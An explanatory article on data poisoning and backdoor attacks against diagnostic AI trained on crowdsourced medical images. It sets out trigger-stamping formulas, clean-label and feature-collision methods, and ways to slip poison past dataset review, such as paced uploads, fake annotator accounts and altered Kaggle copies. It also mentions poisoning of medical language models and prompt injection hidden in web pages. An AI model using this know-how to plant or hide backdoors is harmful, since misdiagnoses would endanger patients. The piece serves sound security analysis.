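# Data poisoning and backdoor attacks on diagnostic AI trained on crowdsourced medical images

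## How a diagnostic model learns from images, and how its training data can be poisoned

A diagnostic model is a program that takes a medical image, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of a mole, and returns a diagnosis or a probability of disease. It learns to do this from thousands of labelled images, so anyone who can change the images or labels has some influence over its diagnoses. In data poisoning, an attacker adds, alters or relabels training images to make the model misbehave. One form of poisoning plants a backdoor, a learned rule that makes the model give the attacker's answer when an image contains a particular mark, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on other images.

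A dataset is crowdsourced when its images or labels come from many contributors whom its maintainer does not employ or fully vet. These contributors include volunteers who mark up scans online, paid annotators, members of the public who upload photographs of their skin, and hospitals that pool their records. Hospitals count because the maintainer receives their files and labels without having seen anyone make them. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that dataset builders often invite outsiders to contribute, whereas computer security traditionally works by keeping them out. An outsider can leave corrupted files on the web for a collector to find, or send them directly to whoever compiles the dataset.

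The US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when the target was a program that generated signatures for computer worms. It also describes a 2008 attack in which spam padded with ordinary words trained spam filters to block legitimate mail. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) later extended backdoor attacks to image classifiers in *BadNets*.

### Training an image classifier

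To a computer, an X-ray is a grid of brightness values. An image classifier is a mathematical function that passes those values through layers of calculations to produce a probability for each diagnosis. The function has a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the most common design, many of the parameters are arranged in filters, small grids that slide over the image and respond to local patterns such as an edge or a bright spot.

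Before training, the model's parameters are arbitrary, and so are its answers. The training program gives the model a small batch of labelled images and computes a loss, a number that is low when the model gave the correct label a high probability and high when it did not. A common choice is the negative logarithm of that probability. The loss is then about 0.05 for a probability of 0.95, and about 3.0 for a probability of 0.05. The program next uses calculus to compute the gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would raise or lower the loss. It moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then goes on to the next batch. One pass through all the images is called an epoch, and training usually takes many.

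In the notation of Gu and colleagues, training adjusts the parameters Θ to minimise the sum of L(F_Θ(x_i), z_i) over all training samples, where x_i is an image, z_i its label, F_Θ the model and L the loss. Nothing in that sum requires the model to rely on signs of disease. Suppose an intensive care unit uses a portable X-ray machine that prints a small letter in the corner of each image, and patients there have pneumonia more often than other patients. A filter that responds to the letter lowers the loss, so training tends to strengthen it, just as it would strengthen a filter that responds to fluid in the lung.

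Developers check the trained model on a held-out test set of images not used in training. This catches a model that has merely memorised its training images, but not one that relies on the printed letter if the test images come from the same hospital, because the letter predicts pneumonia there too. Models can also fit wrong labels. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which neural networks fitted completely random labels with zero training error, then failed on test data. NIST cites a related theoretical result that, without some further assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data.

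### What attackers aim at and what they alter

The crudest aim is to make the model worse for everybody. NIST calls this availability poisoning and notes that it usually shows up in routine performance figures because the drop is large. Developers can rely on those figures only if their test images are trustworthy.

An attacker with a narrower aim tries to make the model fail only on chosen cases, either a single patient's scan or a subpopulation whose members share some features, while other patients get the usual quality of diagnosis. The attacker does not need to alter the patient's image at diagnosis because the fault is already in the model's parameters. With a backdoor, the attacker need not choose the patients in advance, because the model is meant to assign any image that carries the trigger to the target class, the diagnosis the attacker wants.

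Label flipping changes the labels of samples and leaves the images untouched. For two classes coded 0 and 1, Zhao and colleagues write it as LF(y) = 1 − y, so the label of a chosen image changes from "pneumonia" to "healthy" or the reverse. With more than two classes, the new label is a random wrong one. A paid annotator could do this without any skill in image editing. Degrading a whole model this way may require a large percentage of poisoned samples, according to NIST, but label flipping can also serve a narrower aim if the attacker picks the samples well.

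Attackers usually plant a backdoor by altering both an image and its label, but a radiologist who opens the file will then see pneumonia labeled "healthy". In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters images whose labels still look correct to a reviewer. In one version that Goldblum and colleagues describe, the attacker takes images that belong to the target class, distorts them slightly so that their normal features are harder to learn from, and adds the trigger. The trigger is then the easiest feature for the model to associate with the correct label. NIST considers such attacks more realistic because contributors often don't control the labels, but adds that they typically need more poisoned samples. For example, someone who uploads a photograph of a mole for a dermatologist to label later doesn't control its label.

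An evasion attack, unlike poisoning, leaves the training data alone and alters only the image shown to a finished model. The attacker looks for a weakness left by normal training and often exploits it with faint noise computed for one particular image. A backdoor attacker creates the weakness beforehand and can then exploit it by adding the same simple mark to many images. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only kind in the literature that requires control of both training and test data. This requirement matters in a hospital because a contributor to a public dataset may have no way to alter the scans that the finished model reads.

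### From a stamped X-ray to a learned rule

Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability Matters*, write the stamping of an image as

x' = x(1 − m) + r·m

Here x is the original image, x' is the stamped image, r is the mark, and m is the mask, a grid the same size as the image with the value 1 where the mark goes and 0 everywhere else. The multiplication is pixel by pixel, so the formula gives x' = x where m is 0 and x' = r where m is 1.

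For example, an attacker could add a black square three pixels wide to the chest X-ray of a patient with pneumonia, where brightness runs from 0 for black to 255 for white. A pixel of brightness 140 outside the square stays at 140 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 140, while one inside it becomes 140 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. Nine pixels turn black, and the lungs in the image are unchanged. The attacker then changes the label from "pneumonia" to the target class, "healthy", contributes the file, and does the same with X-rays of other pneumonia patients.

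Months later, the finished model is in use, and a new patient with pneumonia has an X-ray. The model correctly labels the unaltered image "pneumonia". If someone applies the same formula to the image before the model processes it, the model labels it "healthy", even though this patient was never in the dataset.

A rough calculation with invented figures shows why a model would learn a nine-pixel stamp. Suppose the training set has 10,000 images, 100 of them stamped, and the model, partway through training, already reads lungs well. It gives the labelled diagnosis a probability of 0.95 on each of the 9,900 unstamped images, for a total loss of about 508. The stamped images are labelled "healthy" but show the lungs of pneumonia patients, so the model gives that label a probability of only 0.05 on each, which adds about 300 to the loss. The 1 per cent of images that are stamped therefore produce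 more than a third of the total loss.

The next gradient steps will favour changes that lower the 300 without raising the 508. A general shift towards "healthy" would worsen predictions on the correctly labelled pneumonia cases. Memorising a hundred separate patients would take a hundred separate adjustments, but the black square appears in every stamped image and in no other, so a single adjustment covers them all. Goldblum and colleagues explain more generally that a poisoned image's content conflicts with its label, and only an easily learned trigger connects the two. They also clarify that an attacker need not run the whole training process, as the attacker in *BadNets* did. In the same year as *BadNets*, Chen and colleagues showed that inserting samples is enough, and they needed far fewer of them. Inserting samples is all a contributor to a crowdsourced dataset can do.

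### Why normal accuracy survives

No clean image contradicts the rule "trigger means target class", because no clean image contains the trigger. For example, suppose a very simple model computes a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d·x_d and classifies the image as "healthy" when the score is high. If x_d measures the presence of the black square, it is 0 in every clean image, so the last term is 0 whatever the weight w_d is. The gradient for w_d is proportional to x_d, so it is also 0, and no number of additional clean images would change the weight. Only the stamped images, where x_d is nonzero, determine w_d.

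Deep networks are messier, but Gu and colleagues observed something close to this in them. They used images of handwritten digits, and their trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which they had checked was dark in all the clean images. They tested 90 versions of the attack, one for each pair of true and false digits. The error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without poisoned images, and in some versions it was slightly lower. When the trigger was present, the network nearly always gave the attacker's chosen digit. The researchers found filters in the first layer that seemed to respond to the trigger alone. In a second network, trained to recognize traffic signs, they found groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. Clean images never activate such neurons, so a good result on a clean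 test set is no evidence against a backdoor.

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, developed this into a theory for two-class problems. They describe the attack as "learning two classifiers in one", because the model must apply the correct classifier to ordinary inputs and the attacker's to marked ones. Whether one model can do both depends on its memorization capacity, which is roughly the number of irrelevant sets of inputs to which a model could assign arbitrary labels without changing any answer on real data. If that capacity is above zero for inputs the trigger can reach, a backdoor exists. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) restates the theorem with its converse, that a capacity of zero rules out a backdoor under the same conditions, and adds that a capacity of k lets an attacker install k different triggers at once.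 Some learning problems are therefore immune in principle, but those that large image networks are trained on are unlikely to be, since these networks can memorise random labels.

Theory also suggests measuring an attack by the number of poisoned samples rather than their share of the data. For one family of simple models, Manoj and Blum prove that an attack succeeds once the number of poisoned samples passes a threshold that depends on the model's flexibility and the success rate the attacker wants, but not on the number of clean samples. As the clean data grow, the poisoned share can therefore shrink towards zero while the attack still works. For a modern network, the flexibility term is so large that the bound gives no usable figure, so the number has to come from experiments.

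Using clean images after training differs from mixing them with poisoned images during training. According to Goldblum and colleagues, retraining only the last layer of a network on clean data can leave a basic backdoor harmful, while retraining every layer virtually eliminates it. A likely reason is that in real networks the filters that detect a trigger also respond slightly to clean images, so they change when every layer is retrained. Training a replacement network can also get rid of the backdoor. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, took networks with four ordinary kinds of trigger and trained new networks to imitate their outputs on clean photographs. The triggers worked on 96 to 100 per cent of images in the original networks but on less than 1 per cent in the new ones, which had been given no triggered images to imitate.

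### Measuring an attack

The poison count and the poisoning rate describe the attacker's effort. The count is the number of poisoned samples, and the rate is their share of the training set. The remaining measures describe the model. The table continues the invented pneumonia example, with a test set of 200 pneumonia patients and 800 healthy people.

| Measure | Definition | Invented counts | Value |
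|---|---|---|---|
| Poison count | Number of poisoned training samples | 100 stamped and relabelled X-rays | 100 |
| Poisoning rate | Poisoned samples as a share of the training set | 100 of 10,000 | 1% |
| Clean accuracy | Share of ordinary test images, without a trigger, that the model gets right | 940 of 1,000 | 94% |
| Sensitivity | Share of patients with the disease whom the model flags | 180 of 200 | 90% |
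| AUROC | Probability that a random diseased case scores above a random healthy one | 152,000 of 160,000 possible pairs | 0.95 |
| Attack success rate | Share of triggered test images, not already in the target class, that the model assigns to it | 190 of 200 | 95% |

Clean accuracy is a poor guide when most people in the test set are healthy. If 800 of 1,000 people are healthy, a model that called everyone healthy would be 80 per cent accurate but have a sensitivity of zero. AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this problem because it compares the scores of diseased cases with those of healthy ones; 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If poisoning lowered every patient's score by the same amount, an AUROC of 0.95 would stay the same, but fewer patients would cross the cut-off for a positive result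 and sensitivity would fall.

The attack success rate leaves out images already in the target class. In the example, even a model with no backdoor would call most of the 800 healthy people healthy, stamped or not, and counting them would give it a "success rate" of about 78 per cent. Without them, the rate would still be 10 per cent, because a model with no backdoor and the same sensitivity misses 20 of the 200 pneumonia patients. The background rate can be much higher in real experiments. Nwadike and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the model gave the target disease a probability of at least 0.6. By that standard, the success rate for a control model trained on clean data peaked at 0.574 during training, with wide variation between runs, so an attack success rate of 60 per cent in that setting would have been weak evidence of a backdoor.

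## Two assessments of the danger

Experiments leave little doubt that poisoning can work in a laboratory, but researchers disagree about how much hospitals should worry. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) argue that one employee with a few hundred files could compromise almost any kind of clinical model, and that the hospital would probably take months to notice. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) reran several well-known attacks under more ordinary training conditions and found that most usually failed. Abtahi and colleagues cite that paper to support their case, so part of the disagreement is over what the same experiments show.

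### The case for alarm

Abtahi and colleagues claim that 100 to 500 poisoned samples are enough to compromise a health care model, whatever the size of its training set. They put the typical attack success rate at 60 per cent or more and estimate that discovery commonly takes 6 to 12 months.

Abtahi and colleagues argue that 250 poisoned images are enough to teach a model a backdoor, even among a million clean ones, because a model learns by repeated exposure. Over three to five epochs, those images give it 750 to 1,250 exposures to the backdoor, which they consider sufficient regardless of the amount of clean data. Every epoch repeats the clean images too, though, so repetition alone doesn't make the amount of clean data irrelevant. It would be irrelevant if no clean image contained the trigger, but that is true only of some triggers.

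Abtahi and colleagues assume the attacker is an ordinary employee, such as a radiology technician, data analyst or research coordinator, who can add files to the data collection. The attacker knows roughly what kind of model the hospital trains but has no access to its code, the training servers or the system that later reads patients' scans. The motive might be to harm a particular group of patients, damage a rival health system or make money. Hospitals check incoming data for wrong labels and technical faults, not for sabotage, so Abtahi and colleagues expect well-made poisoned data to pass. Defenders also have to protect every point where data enter, because an attacker needs only one.

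They reviewed research on security and medical AI from 2019 to 2025, chose 41 core studies, and used the results to construct eight scenarios, but ran no attacks themselves. Three scenarios concern images, at least in part: a hospital's pneumonia detector, a pathology classifier that 20 to 50 institutions train jointly, and a large foundation model that a vendor pretrains on broad data and 50 to 200 institutions then adapt to their own tasks. The other five concern a language model that recommends drugs, an operating-room scheduler, fake patient visits that an automated note-taker records as real, organ allocation, and the rationing of intensive care in a crisis.

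In the pneumonia scenario, someone with access to the hospital's image archive adds 250 to 300 poisoned images while the hospital is gathering data to retrain its model. These make up about 0.025 per cent of the million training images. The retrained model then misses pneumonia in patients from particular demographic groups. Because some groups already receive worse care, staff may attribute the missed cases to that instead of investigating. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that this attack would go unnoticed for 6 to 12 months. Their paper opens with a separate story about early lung cancer, also with about 250 poisoned images in a million, in which the attack is discovered years later through a retrospective study of patients' outcomes.

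An insider without access to the deployed system cannot stamp a black square on a new patient's X-ray, but could use a demographic trait as the trigger because it already shows in the patient's body. Abtahi and colleagues cite research in which AI models recognised patients' race from medical images, so such a trigger is at least conceivable.

The same choice makes the figure of 250 images much harder to believe, because a demographic trait, unlike a stamped square, appears in many clean images. Suppose one patient in ten belongs to the group, and one in twenty of those has pneumonia. A million clean images would then include 5,000 correctly labelled pneumonia cases from the group, each of which would counteract the rule the model learns from the 250 poisoned images. The main image experiments that Abtahi and colleagues cite, including *BadNets*, used artificial marks that clean images lack,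 so a count from those experiments may be far too low for this scenario.

Abtahi and colleagues acknowledge much of the uncertainty. They describe the scenarios as projections, "not documented incidents", and say they based the detection times on expert judgement informed by the published experiments. They estimate 6 to 24 months for backdoored systems in general, but more than a year for the jointly trained pathology model and three to five years for organ allocation. They also grade their confidence in each of the eight scenarios. None gets "high", which would require direct support from empirical studies relevant to health care. Five, including the pneumonia scenario, get "medium", and three get "low".

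They say less about how their choice of studies affects the figure of 60 per cent. They gave priority to papers that reported reproducible attacks with quantitative results, and such papers mostly describe attacks that worked in settings their designers had chosen. The figure is therefore closer to a summary of published successes than to an estimate of what a contributor to a real dataset would achieve. For convolutional networks, their table gives success rates of 70 to 95 per cent, but most of the evidence comes from everyday photographs, with only "some medical imaging datasets". For vision transformers, the table gives 65 to 85 per cent and cites a 2018 paper that predates the design, although a supplement lists further references.

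### Supporting evidence from medical text

Experiments on medical language models lend the alarm some support. Alber, Yang and colleagues published the best-known of these in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. According to the medical centre NYU Langone, the researchers simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular collection of training text, by adding AI-written medical misinformation. Corrupting as little as 0.001 per cent of the training data significantly raised the risk of harmful output, and the most popular public benchmarks failed to detect the poisoned models. The team also showed how an attacker could hide fake articles in the invisible code of web pages for data collectors to copy. One example was an invented study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

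*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a 4.8 per cent increase in harmful answers and describes the attack as cheap and technically simple. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* cites the same experiment as proof that the clinical stakes "are not theoretical", and adds that experts could not realistically screen such large datasets by hand.

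This is indirect evidence about image models. It shows that a model can pass its usual tests after someone has corrupted its training data, as Abtahi and colleagues expect of diagnostic models. But the false articles made the model more likely to produce harmful text in general, without a trigger, and an increase of 4.8 per cent is a much weaker effect than that of a backdoor that works on 60 per cent of triggered images. The tiny percentage of corrupted data also makes the attack sound smaller than it is, because 0.001 per cent of 100 billion training tokens (the word fragments that language models read) is still a million tokens.

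### What happened when researchers reran the attacks

Schwarzschild and colleagues began by noting that respondents in a survey of 28 organisations worried more about poisoning than about any other attack on machine learning. But researchers had each tested their own poisoning methods differently, sometimes on a single pair of classes and with only 10 to 50 trials. Their results could not show which method was the most dangerous, or whether any of them would work in a realistic setting.

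The researchers concentrated on four clean-label attacks. Feature collision has no trigger and aims to make the model misclassify one particular image, x_t. The attacker starts from an ordinary image x_b and searches for an altered version x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(x_t)‖² + β‖x − x_b‖²

Here f is the part of the network that turns an image into features, the list of numbers from which the last layer chooses a class. The first term pulls the features of the altered image x towards those of x_t, while the second, weighted by β, keeps x looking like the original. In a medical version, x_b would be a scan of a healthy patient and x_t a scan of one with pneumonia. A model that learns to label x "healthy" would then tend to label x_t "healthy" too, because the two have nearly the same features. The convex polytope attack also targets one image, but the attacker makes several poisoned images whose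 features surround those of x_t, so that the features of x_t are a weighted average of theirs.

The remaining attacks plant backdoors. In the clean-label backdoor, which Turner, Tsipras and Madry introduced in 2018, the attacker distorts images of the target class and adds a small patch to them. In the hidden-trigger backdoor, the attacker makes normal-looking images whose features match those of patched images, so the patch never appears in the training set.

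Schwarzschild and colleagues first rebuilt each attack in its original setting, using CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. They ran 100 trials of each attack with randomly chosen images, then changed one condition at a time. The table gives the success rates in per cent. A dash means the original setting already met the condition.

| Attack | Poison count | Original setting | Standard training | Common network | Fainter distortion | Separate pretraining | Unfamiliar network |
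|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 50 | 92 | 51 | 4 | 7 | 16 | 4 |
| Convex polytope | 5 | 88 | 12 | – | 80 | 100 | 16 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 500 | 86 | 1 | 80 | 10 | 2 | – |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 800 | 69 | 11 | 18 | 59 | 25 | 2 |

"Standard training" means that the developer uses the most common training algorithm, rescales the brightness values, and randomly flips and crops the images. The "common network" is ResNet-18, a widely used design. "Fainter distortion" limits the change in any pixel to 8 of 255 brightness levels. With "separate pretraining", the model first learns from a different set of photographs. With an "unfamiliar network", the developer uses a different design from the one the attacker used to compute the poison. Each attack is weak under at least one of these conditions, and standard training alone cut the success rate of three of the four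 to 12 per cent or less.

Much of this brittleness probably arises because the attacker optimises the distortions for one particular network. Another network extracts different features, so images with nearly the same features in the first may have very different features in the second. Random flips and crops also change the pixels that the attacker computed. Attacks on a single image depend on that exact image. When the researchers mirrored the target photograph, the success rate of feature collision fell to 7 per cent and that of convex polytope to 40 per cent. An attacker who wanted one patient misdiagnosed would rarely have that patient's future X-ray to work from.

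A backdoor's success depended heavily on the size of its patch. The hidden-trigger backdoor had a success rate of 69 per cent with a patch eight pixels wide, which covers about a sixteenth of a CIFAR-10 photograph, but only 20 per cent with a patch three pixels wide.

Schwarzschild and colleagues then built a common benchmark that used the same randomly drawn images for every attack, the lower distortion limit, and a patch five pixels wide for backdoors. In one part, they trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, or 1 per cent of the training set. The clean-label backdoor succeeded in 1 per cent of trials and the hidden-trigger backdoor in under 3 per cent. The researchers concluded that many published methods pose no practical threat.

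They did, however, call some recent methods a "cause for practitioner concern". One of these, Witches' Brew, had an average success rate of 26 per cent in the same test, ranging from 8 per cent on one network design to 45 per cent on another. Another, Bullseye Polytope, succeeded in 44 per cent of trials on a different photograph collection. An attacker can also prepare for an unfamiliar network by computing the poison on several networks at once. This raised the success rate of feature collision on unfamiliar networks from 17 to 69 per cent when 250 of 2,500 training images were poisoned. That poisoning rate, 10 per cent, is far above the 0.025 per cent in the pneumonia scenario, but the improvement shows that some of the brittleness comes from how little effort the attacker made.

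The benchmark's most important gap is that it omits the simplest attack, which is to change the labels. Every method it tests leaves labels unchanged and has to rely on fragile distortions instead. A hospital that contributes both images and labels can stamp a mark on an X-ray and change its label without computing anything about any network. Low scores for clean-label attacks therefore give little reassurance about attacks that change labels. The benchmark also contains no medical images, and some of its conditions may not apply to them. For instance, a developer might leave mirror flips out of training on chest X-rays because the heart normally lies towards the left.

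*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) later made the same complaint about unrealistic tests in federated learning, in which participants train a shared model on their own data and exchange only updates to its parameters. Under practical conditions, backdoors were less reliable and shorter-lived than idealised tests had suggested, and they tended to make the model worse at its ordinary task. Several still worked well on standard image and text collections, including CIFAR-10. The study makes the pathology scenario of Abtahi and colleagues, in which one compromised hospital corrupts the model for everyone, less plausible but does not rule it out.

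Another reason to rank poisoning lower, at least for language models, comes from *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, which warns that attackers can hide malicious instructions in a web page or clinical note that a trained model later reads. For tools that look up documents or take actions, the paper describes this danger as often more pressing than poisoned training data.

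### Why both groups reject the poisoning rate

Schwarzschild and colleagues object to the poisoning rate because it makes experiments with different dataset sizes look comparable when they are not. They held the rate at 1 per cent while increasing the training set from 500 images to 50,000, so the number of poisoned images rose from 5 to 500. The success rate of the convex polytope attack fell from 100 to 26 per cent, while that of the clean-label backdoor attack rose from about 6 to 92 per cent.

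Abtahi and colleagues object because they think a low rate gives false comfort. A poisoning rate of 0.025 per cent in a million images is 250 files, which they consider enough. They cite Schwarzschild and colleagues on the flaw in percentages, but go further by treating the number of poisoned images as decisive. The experiment cannot support that step because the number of poisoned images and the size of the dataset increased together. Some of its results even count against the claim. The clean-label backdoor succeeded only about 4 per cent of the time with 100 or 200 poisoned images, 30 per cent with 300 and 68 per cent with 400, although Abtahi and colleagues call all of those numbers sufficient.

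### The questions in dispute

How easily an attacker can get enough poisoned samples into a dataset depends on how the data are collected. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and found that the largest single source supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results. Someone who controls one website may therefore have little influence over a dataset gathered this way. A single contributor could have more influence over pooled hospital data. Abtahi and colleagues give the example of 50 institutions that each contribute 20,000 images, where one institution could hide 250 poisoned images in 1.25 per cent of its own files.

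The two assessments also differ on how many poisoned samples an attack needs. Abtahi and colleagues expect a few hundred to be enough at any scale, while the results of Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that the number depends on the attack, network and training method. The most useful evidence would come from tests on medical images using attacks that a contributor could carry out, including simply stamping a mark on an image and changing its label.

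Detection is harder to judge because weak experiments can make a defence, like an attack, look more effective than it is. Abtahi and colleagues expect ordinary checks to miss the poison. They propose running models from different vendors, or older versions of the same model, side by side and looking for disagreements that cluster in one group of patients, but they acknowledge that nobody has validated this in a clinic. Schwarzschild and colleagues noticed that some supposedly clean poisoned images were visibly altered, including one of a cat that feature collision had made unrecognisable. A human reviewer might catch such images, but this doesn't show that automated screening works. *SoK* (2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, found that researchers had tested the vast majority of defences only against outdated attacks with changed labels, often on toy datasets. Its warning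 about a false sense of security applies to anyone who relies on screening.

The last dispute is over harm to patients. A backdoor can hurt someone only if a hospital uses the model, the trigger appears in a patient's image, and the wrong answer changes that patient's care. Abtahi and colleagues think the damage could continue for months or years, partly because privacy law makes it harder to compare records across patients and institutions. They based their estimate on constructed scenarios, and Schwarzschild and colleagues measured only misclassified photographs. Neither group tested whether a doctor looking at the same scan would catch the mistake.

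## How poisoned samples can enter crowdsourced medical datasets

Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues explain in *Copycats* (2024) that medical image datasets used to cover only tens or hundreds of patients, because hospitals had to protect patients' privacy and expert labels were expensive. A single hospital may also see too few patients with a rare disease to train a model on its own data. Developers therefore pool the datasets they can find. For example, *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) combines 29 public datasets into a collection of 1,135,082 skin images. Some dataset builders have also avoided the cost of expert labels by using software to extract diagnoses from written reports, which makes the labels less reliable.

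What an attacker can do to such a collection depends mainly on whether a contributor controls the image, the label or both.

### Photographs uploaded by the public

*Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads* (Ward, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google's Skin Condition Image Network (SCIN) collected photographs from strangers. From March 2023, adults in the United States who searched on their phones for phrases such as "hives on skin" could see an advertisement inviting them to contribute. Those who consented online uploaded one to three photographs and could add their age, symptoms and other details. SCIN received 5,749 submissions in 251 days.

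Reviewers and software removed 118 submissions that were spam or showed no skin condition, 267 duplicates, and 331 that raised safety concerns, such as the possible presence of a child. That left 5,033 submissions with 10,408 images. A trained team also redacted faces, tattoos and other identifying features, and a reverse web search excluded photographs that had near-identical copies online.

Dermatologists supplied the diagnoses afterwards, which prevents contributors from simply flipping labels but does not prevent clean-label poisoning. A contributor might still influence the label through the self-reported symptoms, which the dermatologists could also see. The dermatologists could judge whether a photograph showed skin and which conditions it resembled, but not whose skin it was or whether someone had edited the file. Redacting text and tattoos would also remove some conspicuous triggers,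 but the listed checks do not include one for faint changes to pixels.

The slow intake offers some protection. To add 250 images, about the number in Abtahi and colleagues' lung cancer scenario, an attacker would need at least 84 submissions. SCIN received a median of 22 submissions a day, so a burst of that size would stand out if anyone were watching for it. An attacker could instead make one submission every three days over the whole campaign, and the 250 images would still make up more than 2 per cent of the dataset.

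### Labels from crowd annotators

An annotator controls labels but not images. In medical projects, annotators may be clinicians, PhD students or paid workers at technology companies, according to Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues. A maintainer who can't vet every annotator can have several people label each image and use the majority label.

Suppose that a share a of the annotators collude on false labels, that honest annotators are always right, and that the maintainer picks three annotators at random for each image. The colluders decide the label if they hold at least two of the three votes. The probability that they hold exactly two is 3a²(1 − a), because any one of the three annotators could be the honest one. The probability that they hold all three is a³. Their total chance of capturing the label is therefore

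3a²(1 − a) + a³

If a is 10 per cent, this comes to 0.027 + 0.001, or 2.8 per cent. The table extends the calculation to other cases.

| Colluding share | One vote | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| 60% | 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |

Majority voting works well against a small group of colluders. In a set of 10,000 images, colluders who make up a tenth of the annotators would decide about 280 labels with three votes per image and about 86 with five. If colluders make up 30 per cent, moving from three votes to five requires two-thirds more labelling work and prevents only about a quarter of the false labels. Once colluders outnumber honest annotators, extra votes increase the number of false labels.

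A small group that always votes falsely also leaves a record of disagreement with other annotators. If each image gets three votes and 10 per cent of annotators collude, at least one colluder votes on 27.1 per cent of the images, but honest annotators outvote the colluders on about nine-tenths of those. A maintainer who tracks how often each annotator disagrees with the majority would probably notice. The colluders could hide by labelling most images honestly and lying only about a chosen diagnosis.

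Fake accounts undermine the calculation because the maintainer can't tell how many people are behind the accounts. If 70 honest annotators have one account each, a single attacker with 30 accounts controls 30 per cent of all accounts, and one with 105 controls 60 per cent. The formula also assumes that images are assigned to annotators at random. If annotators can choose which images to label, an attacker can send three fake accounts to the same image and decide its label every time.

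Colluding annotators can do more damage when honest annotators also make mistakes, because a lone colluder wins a majority vote of three if one honest annotator errs. Suppose each honest annotator gets a two-way choice wrong 20 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The majority is then wrong on 10.4 per cent of images without any attack, and on 19.1 per cent if a tenth of the annotators collude. The attack adds almost 9 percentage points, compared with 2.8 if honest annotators made no mistakes.

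Annotators often make the same mistakes. If a melanoma looks like a harmless mole in a photograph, most annotators will label it a mole, and asking more of them won't correct the label. These errors also make an attack harder to detect, because a deliberately false label on a difficult image looks like an ordinary mistake.

Many medical labels don't come from a vote. In SCIN, three dermatologists reviewed each of the first 750 submissions that came with health and demographic details, but only one reviewed each of the rest. A dishonest reviewer could have chosen every label for the submissions they reviewed alone. SCIN's protection came from its choice of reviewers, ten board-certified dermatologists with an average of almost 15 years' experience.

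Annotators can't add a trigger to an image, but they might use a mark that is already there. For instance, some skin photographs contain a ruler, and colluding annotators could mislabel only those. Any photographs with rulers that kept their correct labels would weaken the backdoor.

### Copies on sharing platforms

Kaggle and Hugging Face are websites where users publish datasets for others to download. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues searched both for copies of well-known medical collections, including the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive, a large public set of skin lesion images. In May 2024, they found 640 ISIC-related datasets on Kaggle and 27 on Hugging Face. The versions on Kaggle take up 2.35 terabytes, about 60 times as much as the 38 gigabytes of original ISIC challenge data.

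In October 2024, researchers counted copies of medical datasets on Kaggle, including altered versions and bundles of several datasets. Some versions were useful adaptations, with cropped images or added outlines of the lesions. But several popular ones, with about 13,000 downloads, lacked a source or a licence.

| Original dataset | Images | Copies on Kaggle | Copies with a stated licence | Copies with any description |
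|---|---|---|---|---|
| BraTS | Brain MRI | 383 | 30.0% | 92.4% |
| HAM10000 | Skin lesions | 141 | 42.6% | 26.9% |
| NIH-CXR14 | Chest X-rays | 47 | 59.6% | 97.9% |
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays | 47 | 19.1% | 10.6% |
| LIDC-IDRI | Lung CT | 43 | 20.9% | 18.6% |
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-rays | 13 | 46.2% | 23.1% |

One of ten copies of the skin dataset PAD-UFES-20 contained ISIC images instead, and a dataset titled "ACDC lung" contained images of hearts. These look like accidents, and Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues don't report any sabotage. But platforms that let users publish heart images under a lung title are unlikely to catch a few hundred changed labels.

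Someone who publishes a copy of a dataset controls every image and label in it and bypasses the original maintainer's review. The attack affects only developers who choose that copy, but Kaggle's search rankings may not help them avoid it. Kaggle ranks results using a usability score, which rewards features such as a cover image, a description and a stated source. None of these shows that the labels are correct. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found problems even in datasets that scored 100 per cent, some of which gave sources as vague as "uses internet sources".

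A developer who has the original image can compare it with the copy, but a difference is weak evidence of tampering because many legitimate copies are cropped or resized. Matching copies can also be hard. *Dataset Collections* (2026), an audit of 1,034 public datasets of three-dimensional scans, found that 64,888 scans had at least one duplicate. Standard matching missed many duplicates, and the researchers found another 62,436 duplicate pairs by adapting the software to particular datasets or tracing overlaps by hand.

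Corrections to a dataset may not reach copies hosted elsewhere. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues note that the LIDC-IDRI website announces errors and updated labels in red text, which someone who downloads a copy from Kaggle may never see. *In the picture* (2025) proposes a continually updated review that would track public medical datasets and later findings about them.

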